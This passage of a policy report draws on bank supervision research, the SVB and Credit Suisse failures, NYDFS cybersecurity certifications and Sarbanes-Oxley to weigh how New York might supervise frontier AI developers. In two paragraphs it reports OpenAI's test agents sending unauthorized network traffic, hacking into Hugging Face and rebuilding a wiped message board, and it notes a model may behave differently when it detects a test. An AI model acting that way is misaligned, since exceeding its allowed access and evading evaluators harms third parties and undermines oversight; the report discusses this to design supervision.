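Smaller differences in supervision also seem to matter. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) studies them using the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, whose borders date from 1913. The third-largest bank in the St. Louis district might rank far lower in New York's. According to examiners' time records from 2006 to 2014, roughly the five largest banks in each district received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict.

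The researchers matched these banks with similar ones in other districts that ranked lower there. The top-ranked banks had a 15 to 25 percent lower share of loans in serious arrears, and their earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. The researchers estimated that 20 percent more supervisory time made a bank safer by about as much as extra capital worth 1.5 to 2 percent of its assets.

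The study cannot show which part of the supervisors' work produced the benefit. It leaves out the very largest banks because they had no match, and the supervision of those banks most resembles what Wills and others propose for AI. A top-ranked bank may also differ from its match in ways the data don't capture, such as how much competition it faces.

Who the examiner is also matters. Since the 1990s, many state-chartered banks have alternated between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed the downgrades when their turn came. The gap was widest in the management rating, which leaves the most room for judgment. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital. Some banks began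 tidying their accounts as a federal examination approached.

State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high, and the study found no support for the theory that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. States with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures, though those states may have differed in other ways. These findings give some support to the worry that New York and California could pass matching AI laws and still supervise developers differently.

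Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used the same rotation to study the 2008 financial crisis. Some banks, by chance, had a federal examiner just as the crisis began. Supervisors soon had little time for anything except banks they had already identified as troubled, so a strict first examination led to strict supervision for the rest of the crisis.

The strictly supervised banks admitted more losses and paid smaller dividends. Their failure rate was also 3.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average rate of 3.4 percent. The extra failures don't count much against strict supervision, because many of these banks were already beyond saving. Officials closed them about a year sooner, before they could gamble on a recovery. This saved the insurance fund about 9 percent of a failed bank's assets, compared with an average loss of 23 percent. Strict supervision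 also reduced lending of every kind, including to businesses that were fairly likely to repay. These results come from state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

Studies have reached different conclusions about the economic harm from strict supervision. Hirtle and colleagues found no significant loss of growth. Correia and colleagues found less lending in a crisis, but they cite work by Granja and Leuz in which supervision increased lending by correcting poor management. Strict supervision probably does the most harm when banks are already short of capital and cannot absorb the losses that examiners make them admit.

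### How early examiners see trouble

Most of this research concerned a familiar danger, borrowers who would not repay. Examiners add information here by making banks admit what they know or ought to know. After an examination, a bank within a year of failing had a 30 percent chance of revising its reported equity downward and a 2 percent chance of revising it upward. Correia and colleagues cite a study in which Italian banks were more likely to reclassify loans as bad after unexpected examinations. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a conference summary, describes research in which examiners' ratings largely reflected public data but also contained private insight, with more of it when examiners worked on site.

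Examiners are much better at recognizing a failure that is close than one that is years away. About 550 American banks failed between 2000 and 2023. In the year before they failed, 70 percent of their overall CAMELS ratings were a 5, the worst possible, and 7 percent were a 1 or 2. Over the five years before they failed, more than half of the ratings were a 1 or 2. Further in advance, simple ratios from the banks' public accounts predicted failure better than the examiners did.

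Even the one-year record overstates how well examiners predict failures, because supervisors usually decide when a failing bank closes and so are partly predicting their own decision. In the first version of their paper's abstract, Correia and colleagues credited supervisors with anticipating most failures. In a revised version, they dropped that statement and emphasized that supervisors close banks on the basis of reported equity, which examiners have helped to correct.

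Bank supervisors also have a long record to learn from. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) studies American bank failures from 1863 to 2024 and finds a recurring pattern in which losses mount, capital shrinks, and the bank turns to more expensive funding. The trouble at Silicon Valley Bank was harder to recognize because its losses came from bonds that would almost certainly be repaid.

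### Silicon Valley Bank: detection and escalation

To stop a danger, a supervisor has to notice it, grasp how serious it is, and then escalate from a written finding to stronger measures until the firm fixes the problem. A supervisor that misses or underestimates dangers needs better information or more expertise. If it recognizes them but fails to escalate, it needs more authority, firmer deadlines or more support from its own leaders.

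Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from start-ups and technology companies and quadrupled in size within a few years. According to Tarullo, 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with about 45 percent across the industry. SVB had put much of this money into long-term government and mortgage bonds with an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in interest rates cut their value by roughly 6 percent.

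Late in 2021, the Federal Reserve's supervisors issued six findings about weaknesses in how Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) managed its liquidity. In May 2022 they issued three more, about its board, risk management and internal audit, and that summer they lowered its management rating to "fair". In July SVB had less ready cash than its own stress test called for. Its managers argued that the shortfall was merely "operational". The supervisors apparently accepted this, and they took no action.

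The Federal Reserve was meanwhile raising interest rates unusually fast, with four increases of 0.75 percentage points in 2022. SVB gave up the hedges that would have protected it, and had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. Supervisors raised interest-rate risk with its managers in October and issued a finding in November. They had also begun work on a memorandum of understanding, the usual next step after findings, but had not delivered it more than seven months later.

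On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to take out about $100 billion more the morning after. Regulators closed the bank on March 10. The bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and Correia and colleagues note that its overall rating was still a 2, or "satisfactory".

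SVB's reported capital was well above the legal minimum, because the rules let all but the largest banks leave out losses on bonds they had not sold. Supervision is meant to catch this kind of gap. In its review that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable SVB was becoming as it grew, and that when they did identify weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them.

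The first failure looks more important for the danger that mattered most. Tarullo read the supervisory papers that the Federal Reserve released and found no sign that anyone had grasped how severe the interest-rate risk was. The Federal Reserve's inspector general thought the safety of the bonds had reassured the supervisors. The government was sure to repay the bonds eventually, but a bank that had to sell them early would get much less than it had paid.

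The supervisors were therefore further from saving SVB than the 31 open findings suggest. In most of them, supervisors asked for better procedures. With better stress tests, SVB might have discovered its problem in time, but supervisors did not warn it in any of the findings that a run by its uninsured depositors could force it to sell its bonds at a loss.

A newer review puts more of the blame on escalation. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision announced the first results of this independent investigation in September 2026 (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). Supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before SVB's collapse, according to *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026), while EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) gives the period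 as nine months. Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, reports that the investigators found deep cultural failures in the Federal Reserve's oversight.

The phrase "knew, or should have known" covers two different failures by supervisors: not escalating a problem they knew about, and not detecting one they should have found.

Both official accounts of SVB also have a political side. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, favored tougher supervision, and KQED reports that the review partly blamed looser rules adopted in 2019 and a shift toward less assertive supervision. Bowman commissioned the newer investigation and said its early results supported the changes she wanted in how supervisors report (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). Some observers doubted in advance that the investigation would be apolitical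 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). The supervisory papers, which Tarullo used, are better evidence than either official's summary.

### Signature Bank and Credit Suisse

Signature Bank of New York failed two days after SVB. It too had grown quickly on large uninsured deposits, and it lost a fifth of its deposits within hours on the day SVB closed. The FDIC's own review found that its examiners had criticized Signature's liquidity management for years, that the bank was often slow to respond, and that the FDIC should have escalated sooner. Staff shortages had also delayed some of the examiners' reviews. The examiners had identified the right weakness but did not foresee how fast a run could be.

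An examiner's concern can also stall inside the agency before it reaches the bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed FDIC examiners of large banks. Examiners at two of the banks complained that FDIC managers had changed their conclusions without consulting them or had been unreceptive to different views. The GAO suggested meetings at which managers would have to consult examiners before deciding. It also noted that the FDIC, unlike the other regulators, did not require managers of large-bank cases to rotate off after a few years. Tarullo's point about career incentives would apply here too, since an examiner whose conclusions are softened has little reason to press the next one.

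Credit Suisse is the clearest case of failed escalation. Its problems were public for years, including a loss of about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, an investment firm it had lent to, collapsed. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that required action, 113 of which it classed as high or critical risks. It had also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. Customers withdrew enormous sums in late 2022 and again in March 2023, and the Swiss government then arranged for UBS to take over the bank.

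FINMA argued that it had used its powers fully and needed stronger ones. It asked for the power to fine banks, which it lacks, and for rules that would make individual managers answerable for their areas. Its most drastic sanction, withdrawing the license, was hard to use against a bank whose closure could have set off the crisis FINMA was trying to prevent. But weak powers are only part of the explanation. In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticized FINMA for granting Credit Suisse generous relief from capital requirements in 2017.

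An AI supervisor could end up in FINMA's position if it had extensive access to developers but few ways to make them act. The outside evaluators that Anthropic promised to let in would be in an even weaker position.

### What this evidence can say about AI developers

The causal studies measure average differences across many similar firms. Kandrac and Schlusche studied about 170 thrifts in the affected states and many more elsewhere, and Correia and colleagues studied about 10,000 banks. The United States has roughly five frontier developers. If an AI agency supervised two of them more closely, any difference that followed could easily be due to the companies themselves rather than the supervision.

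The most important harms would also be too rare for counting them to show whether supervision works. Suppose each of five developers had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and supervision cut that to 1 percent. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 36 percent to about 60 percent. That would be a large benefit, but ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that supervision had worked.

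Large banks rarely fail, so Hirtle and colleagues measured bad loans and unsteady earnings instead. They could do this because bankers have long known that these come before failures. An AI supervisor would need similar warning signs, but nobody yet has a record of AI catastrophes to check them against.

The studies are more useful for showing how firms behave under different kinds of oversight. The thrifts reported higher capital while their real position deteriorated, and banks tidied their accounts before a strict examiner arrived. AI developers would have similar reasons to make their summaries look good. This is a reason not to rely entirely on the reports that New York will collect, and to let somebody check the records behind them, sometimes without notice.

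The studies give less support to the idea that examiners would discover new dangers. Bank examiners did well with bad loans, which they had seen thousands of times, and poorly at SVB, where the depositors were an unusual group and interest rates rose unusually fast. Many of the dangers people fear from AI are newer than those at SVB. Of the arguments for AI supervision, the least supported is the common claim that discretion lets officials respond to threats the rule writers didn't anticipate.

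Detection has already failed in this way inside an AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some unauthorized network traffic from OpenAI's agents in May, before the agents hacked into Hugging Face in July. The engineers did not understand what the traffic meant until an audit in July. OpenAI also rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. An outside examiner might have asked more questions about the traffic in May, or might have accepted a routine explanation, as SVB's supervisors apparently did with the cash shortfall.

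Escalation is easier to plan for in advance. American banking law makes some of it automatic through prompt corrective action, which restricts a bank when its capital falls below set levels. Only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 went through this process first, and SVB's reported capital never fell low enough to trigger it. An automatic trigger is only as reliable as the measure it uses, and AI does not yet have a measure comparable to bank capital.

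A law could instead make a missed deadline the trigger. A developer that had not fixed a serious finding by its deadline would lose permission to release its next model, or to use it internally, until it fixed the problem or a named official extended the deadline in writing. Under a rule like this, SVB's supervisors could not have spent seven months on an agreement they never delivered unless an official had signed for the delay. The rule would not help with dangers that examiners had failed to record.

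## What does a signed certification prove?

Examiners are expensive, and New York's AI office has no clear power to send them. A cheaper method is to make a company's leaders check for problems once a year and sign a statement of what they found. DFS has required this of financial firms since 2018 under Part 500, its cybersecurity regulation. The value of the signature depends on how thoroughly the signer checks beforehand and how likely someone is to discover a false statement.

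### What Part 500 requires

Part 500 covers anyone who needs a license, charter or similar authorization under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws, from international banks to small insurance agencies. DFS tightened the rule with its *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), which exempts the smallest firms from some duties.

A firm starts with an assessment of what an intruder could reach and how much harm would follow. This risk assessment determines the design of the firm's cybersecurity program. The firm must review the assessment every year and whenever a change in its business or technology materially changes the risk. For example, an insurer that moved its customer records to an outside cloud provider would have to assess the move and adjust its protections.

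A chief information security officer (CISO) runs the program and reports to the board in writing at least once a year, including on plans to fix material weaknesses. The directors must understand the subject well enough to oversee the program, with advisers if necessary, and must confirm that management has given it enough resources.

An outsider could check some of the requirements quickly. Employees may have access only to the data they need for their jobs, and the firm must review that access every year and end it promptly when somebody leaves. Users must log in with multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a fingerprint or security token, unless the CISO approves an equally secure alternative in writing. At least once a year, qualified testers must try to break into the firm's systems from both outside and inside. Other requirements are more open to dispute, such as fixing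 vulnerabilities in a "timely" way.

The firm must notify DFS within 72 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred at the firm, an affiliate or an outside provider. An incident counts if the firm must report it to another government body, if it is reasonably likely to materially harm normal operations, or if it puts ransomware into a material part of the firm's systems. A firm that pays a ransom must tell DFS within 24 hours and explain its reasons within 30 days.

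The largest firms must also arrange independent audits of their programs. Their internal auditors may do this work if management cannot influence the auditors' decisions.

### The April 15 filing

Under section 500.17(b), every covered firm must file by April 15 each year either a certification that it "materially complied" with Part 500 during the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it did not. A firm that files an acknowledgment must list every section it failed to meet, describe the nature and extent of each failure, and either give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that it has been fixed. The April 2026 filing was the first to cover all of the 2023 amendments, according to Cooley's *NYDFS Refresher Series*.

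DFS's original form, *Certification of Compliance with New York State Department of Financial Services Cybersecurity Regulations*, let the board or a senior officer certify compliance "to the best of" their knowledge. The amended rule requires signatures from both the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer (CISO), or the senior officer responsible for cybersecurity if the firm has no CISO. The signers need enough data and documentation to accurately determine and demonstrate that the firm complied.

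The second signature gives the CISO some leverage. If she refuses to certify because the firm never paid for a repair she asked for, the chief executive has to persuade her, replace her or admit the failure to DFS.

The firm does not have to send its evidence with the form, according to DFS guidance reproduced by Buckley Sandler (2017). It must keep the evidence for five years and produce it on request, along with a record of everything that needed material improvement and what the firm did about it. An examiner can therefore pick one requirement and ask what the chief executive relied on. DFS has also said that a firm cannot rely solely on certifications from others, as reported in Mondaq's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Additional Cybersecurity FAQs*.

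The word "materially" is new. It lets a firm certify even if it has found minor gaps, as BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It?* (2024) points out. DFS has said only that materiality depends on many factors. Presumably a late review of one employee's access is a minor gap and an email system without MFA is a material one. Big I New York, a trade body for insurance agents, sets a stricter test by telling small agencies to work through a checklist and file the acknowledgment if any answer is "no". Two firms with the same small gap could therefore file different forms.

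Admitting noncompliance does not protect a firm from punishment, as Davis Wright Tremaine warns. DFS refused to add such a protection, for reasons the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) quoted in its comments on the amendments. When DFS sets a penalty, it must consider the firm's good faith and whether the firm gave it false or misleading information, so an honest admission might help later. But the admission also gives DFS a signed list of violations, while a doubtful certificate may never attract attention.

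DFS does not appear to publish how many firms choose each form. The number would be useful because if 1 percent of firms admitted noncompliance while examiners found serious violations at 20 percent of the firms they visited, DFS would know not to trust the certificates. In the first year, many firms filed nothing and DFS had to send them notices, according to JD Supra.

### Four certificates from Healthplex

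Healthplex, a Long Island company that manages dental insurance, certified its compliance with Part 500 four years in a row. In late November 2021, a customer service employee received a phishing email about a fax and entered a username and password, which the sender used to open the employee's mailbox. It contained more than 100,000 emails (Data Protection Report, *NYDFS fines licensee $2 million for lack of email retention policy*, 2025) going back 12 years (GRIP, *NYDFS fines dental plan firm $2m in phishing breach*), and many included Social Security numbers, financial details or health information. The breach affected 89,955 people, 63,922 of them in New York (Insurance Journal, 2023).

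Multi-factor authentication (MFA) should have kept someone with only a stolen password out of the email account. Healthplex had used MFA on its previous email system, but when it moved to Office 365 earlier in 2021, it did not check that MFA worked for people who logged in through a web browser. It also had no policy for deleting old email from the new system, so one careless click exposed more than a decade of messages.

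On November 24, a colleague received a suspicious message from the hacked account and told the security team. Healthplex did not notify DFS until April 8, 2022, more than four months later. DFS began its investigation after that report, according to HIPAA Journal. In August 2025 Healthplex agreed to a consent order, under which it paid $2 million and had to hire an outside auditor to check its MFA. DFS found that the company had broken the rules on MFA, data disposal and prompt notice, and had certified compliance when it was not compliant. The state attorney general had already collected $400,000 over the same breach.

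The false certificates came to light because a criminal happened to choose Healthplex, an employee fell for the trick, and the company eventually reported it. If the email had gone to a different company, the certificates might still be in DFS's files as evidence of good security. DFS has penalized other firms for improper certifications, including in a group of cases that brought in $19 million, according to *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*. But an agency that finds false certificates mainly by investigating breaches learns little about firms that haven't been hacked.

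The MFA failure cannot explain why the earliest certificates were wrong, because the old email system had MFA. The 12 years of stored messages suggest that the failure to delete old data began much earlier.

The last certificate is the most troubling. It covered the 2021 calendar year, according to the National Law Review, so it was due on April 15, 2022. If that is right, Healthplex certified a year in which it already knew that someone had broken into its email. Other accounts of the order give different years, and *You've Got Mail* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2025) lists them as 2018 to 2022.

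### How much should a certificate change a regulator's mind?

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms, 800 of which comply with its rule. (These numbers are invented.) All 800 certify that they comply. Of the other 200, 180 also certify and 20 admit that they don't comply. Of the 980 certificates, 800 are true, so a firm that certified has about an 82 percent chance of complying, compared with the 80 percent the regulator would have assumed without certificates.

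Suppose that fear of penalties cuts the false certificates from 180 to 60. The regulator then has 860 certificates, of which about 93 percent are true. It also has 140 admissions instead of 20, each with a list of violations and a date for fixing them. The admissions may be more useful than the certificates, because examiners can use them to decide where to go first.

Fear only affects signers who know about a violation or could find it. To find the one at Healthplex, someone would have had to log in from a web browser and notice that the system didn't require a second factor. Requiring a signature may help mainly by prompting that kind of check. If preparing to sign led 100 of the 200 violators to find and fix their problems, 900 firms would comply. Even if 90 of the remaining 100 still certified falsely, about 91 percent of the certificates would be true. That is slightly lower than the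 93 percent in the case where fear made firms honest, but 100 more firms would be secure.

The result also depends on what share of firms comply. If half did, and 90 percent of the others certified falsely, a firm that certified would have a 53 percent chance of being compliant. If only 30 percent of the others certified falsely, the chance would be 77 percent. Nobody knows what share of AI developers would comply.

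### What happened when executives had to sign the accounts

After frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no material misstatement. They must also state that they have evaluated the company's controls. The law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn (2020) notes that this statement makes it harder for them to deny knowing what the company disclosed.

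Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. The same two officers must certify that the financial report "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's condition, according to the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute*. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if the violation is willful.

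#### Did reporting improve?

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Financial reporting seems to have improved. Companies corrected their past accounts more often at first, probably because people were looking harder, but corrections later became less frequent and the errors less serious. It is hard to attribute the improvement to the act, because it applied to nearly all large public companies at once, so researchers had no similar group for comparison, and stock exchanges changed their own rules at about the same time. The act also created a regulator for auditors, so any improvement could have come from that regulator's inspections instead of the signed certifications.

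The few studies of the signature itself have conflicting results. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that investors barely reacted when the sworn statements came in. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem said (quoted in Yeager 2007, *FSU researcher*). Griffin and Lont found that investors did learn something from them. Either way, share prices are a poor test of whether executives checked their accounts more carefully before signing.

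The evidence is better for section 404, which requires managers to report on their company's financial controls and, at larger companies, requires an outside auditor to check them. Coates and Srinivasan describe a study of companies near the $75 million market value at which section 404 began to apply. Companies just above that value reported their earnings more cautiously than those just below it. A similar, earlier rule for banks, adopted in 1992, made their estimates of loan losses more accurate.

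These results support outside checking more than they support signatures. But Cunningham (2025) argued in testimony to a House committee that regulators should rely more on officer certifications than on audits of controls, because the audits have become costly. They are expensive, especially for small companies, but the evidence that reporting became more accurate comes mainly from the part of the law that Cunningham would cut back.

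#### Did companies admit their weaknesses?

Rice and Weber studied companies that later had to make material corrections to their accounts, and found that only 32.4 percent had previously reported a material weakness in their controls. Not every error comes from a weak control, so this is only a rough guide to how often companies miss or hide a problem. If the same share of violators admitted noncompliance in the example of 1,000 firms, a firm that certified compliance would have about an 86 percent chance of being compliant.

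Rice, Weber and Wu also found that companies that had reported a weakness before correcting their accounts were more likely to face class actions, SEC sanctions and changes of management than companies that had left one unreported. Managers who had reported nothing could plausibly claim that they hadn't known about the weakness, an excuse that certification was supposed to remove.

Disclosure did not guarantee repairs either. Of 733 companies that reported a material weakness in the three years to 2006, 59 percent had fixed it within a year, but 30 percent were still reporting the same weakness after three years. The repair timetable in Part 500's acknowledgment form addresses this problem if DFS follows up.

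#### How often did signers face punishment?

Between 2020 and 2024, the SEC brought fewer than two dozen cases that accused a chief executive or chief financial officer of breaking the certification rule. In fiscal year 2023 alone, it filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds. Both counts come from Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025). The rule covers careless certificates as well as knowingly false ones, but the SEC has never brought a case solely over a careless certificate, and has apparently only once brought one solely over a knowingly false certificate. It normally adds the charge to a fraud case, and most of the targets have run small companies. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) describes enforcement against the leaders of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent".

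Criminal cases have also been difficult. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. Two former executives pleaded guilty to offenses that included false certification, and in October 2003 a grand jury indicted the founder and former chief executive, Richard Scrushy (Washington Legal Foundation, 2004). Scrushy was the first chief executive tried for false certification under section 906. The defense argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and the jury acquitted him (New England Biz Law Update, 2005).

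Cases may be rare because the threat of prison makes executives check their accounts more carefully. But leaders of the largest companies, which include frontier AI developers, can also see that the SEC almost never pursues people like them.

### Britain's alternative: name the person responsible

Under Britain's senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, regulators must approve each senior executive, and each executive has a written statement of the areas he or she is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine the executive if he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. They do not need to prove that the executive signed something false. The bank must also certify each year that certain less senior employees are fit for their jobs.

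In April 2018, for example, the British retail bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system run by Sabis, a company owned by TSB's Spanish parent. The customers' data arrived intact, but the system immediately began to fail. Many customers could not use their accounts, and service did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022.

In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Sabis had given TSB written assurances about its own readiness, and the regulator concluded that Abarca had not done enough to check them. TSB had in effect relied on another company's certificate, which DFS also warns firms against.

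This approach would suit some of the failures at AI developers. If one OpenAI executive had been formally responsible for isolating test environments, a regulator could have asked what she did between May, when engineers first saw the agents' strange network traffic, and the Hugging Face hack in July. "I didn't know" would be a weaker defense than it was for Scrushy, because the regulator would have to prove only that she had failed to take reasonable steps, not that she knew.

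Under this regime, regulators still act mostly after the damage is done. Abarca's fine came five years after the failure, and British regulators have brought few similar cases. Reasonable steps are also hard to define in a field without settled practices, so an AI executive might not know in advance what the regulator would expect.

### What could the head of an AI company honestly sign?

The RAISE Act forbids false statements about catastrophic risk but requires no yearly certification, which DIGIT could probably add by regulation.

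A chief executive can find out whether the company ran its required tests on each model before release, because there should be dated records, but she cannot confirm that the model is safe. A test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that none exists. The model may behave differently when it detects a test, or a user may find a method the testers never tried. If the law required executives to certify safety, overconfident ones would sign more readily than careful ones. Accountants have detailed standards for what "fairly presents" means, but AI developers have no comparable standards for "safe".

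A certificate that a developer followed its process can be true even if the model is dangerous. A developer with a vague framework could also certify compliance more easily than one with a demanding framework. Certificates should therefore confirm specific facts as well as general compliance.

| Subject | What the chief executive would sign | Evidence the company would keep | What could still be wrong |
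|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | "We ran every test our framework requires on the final version of each model before we released it. The attached list gives the dates." | Test results, with a digital fingerprint that ties each result to one version of the model | The tests may be too weak to find the danger |
| Internal use | "This is a complete list of the frontier models our staff used. For each, we give the date of its last safety test and the date we last trained it." | Records of computing use, training logs and approvals | A recently tested model may still have hidden faults |
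| Incidents | "We reviewed every serious alert from our monitoring systems. We reported each one that met the legal definition, and we attach our reasons for not reporting the rest." | The alerts, who reviewed them and when, and the written decisions | The monitors may have missed something |
| Security of the weights | "Only the people and systems on this list could copy our models' weights. Outside testers tried to steal them this year, and we list what we have not yet fixed." | Access logs and the testers' full report | A skilled spy may do better than the testers |
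| Overall risk | "I have read the attached risk assessment and the objections our staff raised. I believe the risk is acceptable, for the reasons given." | The assessment, the objections and the management's answers | The belief may be sincere and mistaken |

In the earlier example, a developer tested its unreleased model in February and then kept training it. The statement on internal use could have exposed that gap, because staff preparing the list would have had to put the dates of the test and the later training side by side. A chief executive who certified only that the company had followed its framework might have signed truthfully, if the framework did not commit the company to retesting after further training.

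The statement on overall risk is an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Under a similar standard, a chief executive who called the risk acceptable while hiding a safety team's written objection could be liable. She probably would not be if she disclosed the objection and explained why she disagreed.

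An annual filing would be too slow for some of these statements. Under Part 500's timetable, a developer that released a model in January 2027 would certify it in April 2028, by which time the company might have replaced it several times. A better rule would require the statement on testing before each release. It would require the statement on internal use every three months, with the risk summaries that large developers must already send to DIGIT. The head of safety could sign both statements, and would then have the same leverage that Part 500 gives a CISO.

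Developers would also need a way to admit failures. A form like DFS's would let a company report that it had skipped a test, explain why and give a date for running it. But a company that fails to follow its own framework violates the RAISE Act, so its report would give the state evidence for a lawsuit. DIGIT could not promise leniency, because the attorney general brings those cases. The attorney general could publish a policy of seeking smaller penalties when a company admits a problem promptly and fixes it, and larger ones when it certifies falsely.

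Someone would still have to check the signed statements. Because there are only a handful of large developers, DIGIT could choose one statement from each company every year and go through all the evidence behind it. The RAISE Act gives DIGIT no express right to inspect a company's records, so DIGIT might have to write the certification rule to require developers to file the evidence with the signed certification.

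## Do fines and other sanctions change what firms do?

A company that puts off an expensive repair, or signs a certificate without checking, is assuming that nobody will notice or that the penalty will be small. DFS's record of penalizing firms under Part 500 since 2021 gives some idea of how risky this has been.

### The penalties under Part 500

By October 2025, DFS had settled with 27 companies over the rule for more than $144 million, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Auto Insurance Providers to Pay New York $19M Over Data Breaches* (2025). About $88 million of that came from three cryptocurrency firms, Coinbase, Robinhood Crypto and Genesis, whose settlements also covered weak controls against money laundering. The table omits those three and lists other cases that involved a security incident, including four from 2026. It counts the months from the first incident to the order. A range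 means accounts of the case give only the year of the first incident. "None reported" means they include no finding of a false certificate.

| Firm | Order | Penalty | Main failing | Months | False certificate | Case began with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential Mortgage Services | March 2021 | $1.5 million | Did not report or fully investigate a breach | 24 | Certified during the examination | Examination |
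| National Securities | April 2021 | $3 million | Missing MFA, two incidents not reported on time | 36 | Yes | Breach |
| First Unum and Paul Revere | May 2021 | $1.8 million | Missing MFA | 28–40 | Yes | Breach |
| Carnival | June 2022 | $5 million | Poor basic protections | 30–41 | Yes | Breach |
| EyeMed | October 2022 | $4.5 million | Email account without MFA | 27 | Yes | Breach |
| OneMain | May 2023 | $4.25 million | Poor password security | 65–76 | None reported | Examination |
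| First American | November 2023 | $1 million | Left a known flaw open | 54 | None reported | Journalist's article |
| GEICO | November 2024 | $9.75 million, with the attorney general | Quoting tools exposed license numbers | About 48 | None reported | Breach |
| Travelers | November 2024 | $1.55 million, with the attorney general | Agents' portal without MFA | 43 | None reported | Breach |
| PayPal | January 2025 | $2 million | A system change exposed Social Security numbers | 25 | None reported | Breach |
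| Healthplex | August 2025 | $2 million | Missing MFA, old email kept | 45 | Yes | Breach |
| Eight auto insurers | October 2025 | $19.1 million in total | Quoting tools exposed license numbers | 46–57 | Some | Breach |
| Delta Dental | April 2026 | $2.25 million | Late report, no proper deletion policy | 35 | None reported | Breach |
| Order Express | August 2026 | $250,000 | Generic risk assessment | 47 | None reported | Breach |
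| Mr. Cooper | November 2026 | $4.75 million | Help desk gave hackers passwords | 36 | None reported | Breach |
| Rocket Mortgage | November 2026 | $2 million | Six unreported incidents, gaps in MFA | 83 | None reported | Examination |

The fastest order came two years after the first incident, and the typical one took more than three years, a period in which an AI developer might replace its models several times. According to Orrick (2023), First American, a title insurer, knew of its flaw as early as 2018, and a journalist revealed in May 2019 that the flaw had exposed 885 million documents. DFS brought charges in July 2020. It settled the case more than three years later on two violations, after alleging many more, as Alston & Bird's *NYDFS Releases Consent Order in First Enforcement Action* recounts.

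Slow penalties also give other firms little warning, and even the early ones did not deter every firm. In spring 2021, DFS penalized National Securities, First Unum and Paul Revere for falsely certifying that they had complied in 2018, when they had not fully set up MFA (Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties*; Paul, Weiss, 2021). Healthplex apparently signed its last false certificate about a year later.

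Direct warnings had mixed results too. In February and March 2021, DFS sent letters warning every firm it regulates about attacks on auto insurers' quoting tools. In April, hackers used stolen credentials to enter Travelers' portal for agents, and Travelers did not notice for more than seven months, according to Hunton's *NY AG and NYDFS Announce $11.3 Million Data Breach Settlement*. Firms that read the letters and fixed their systems would not appear in the table.

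Twelve of the sixteen cases in the table began with a breach and only three with an examination, but those three are important for AI. At Rocket, examiners on site in October 2021 learned of six email break-ins that the company had not reported (LaMantia, *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties*, 2026). DFS also found the 2019 breach at Residential Mortgage Services during a routine examination (Insurance Journal, *New York Regulator Issues Second Enforcement Action Under Cyber Rules*, 2021). The firm had certified its compliance for 2019 while that examination was under way (Regulation Tomorrow). Without examinations, DIGIT would have no comparable way to find incidents that a developer did not report.

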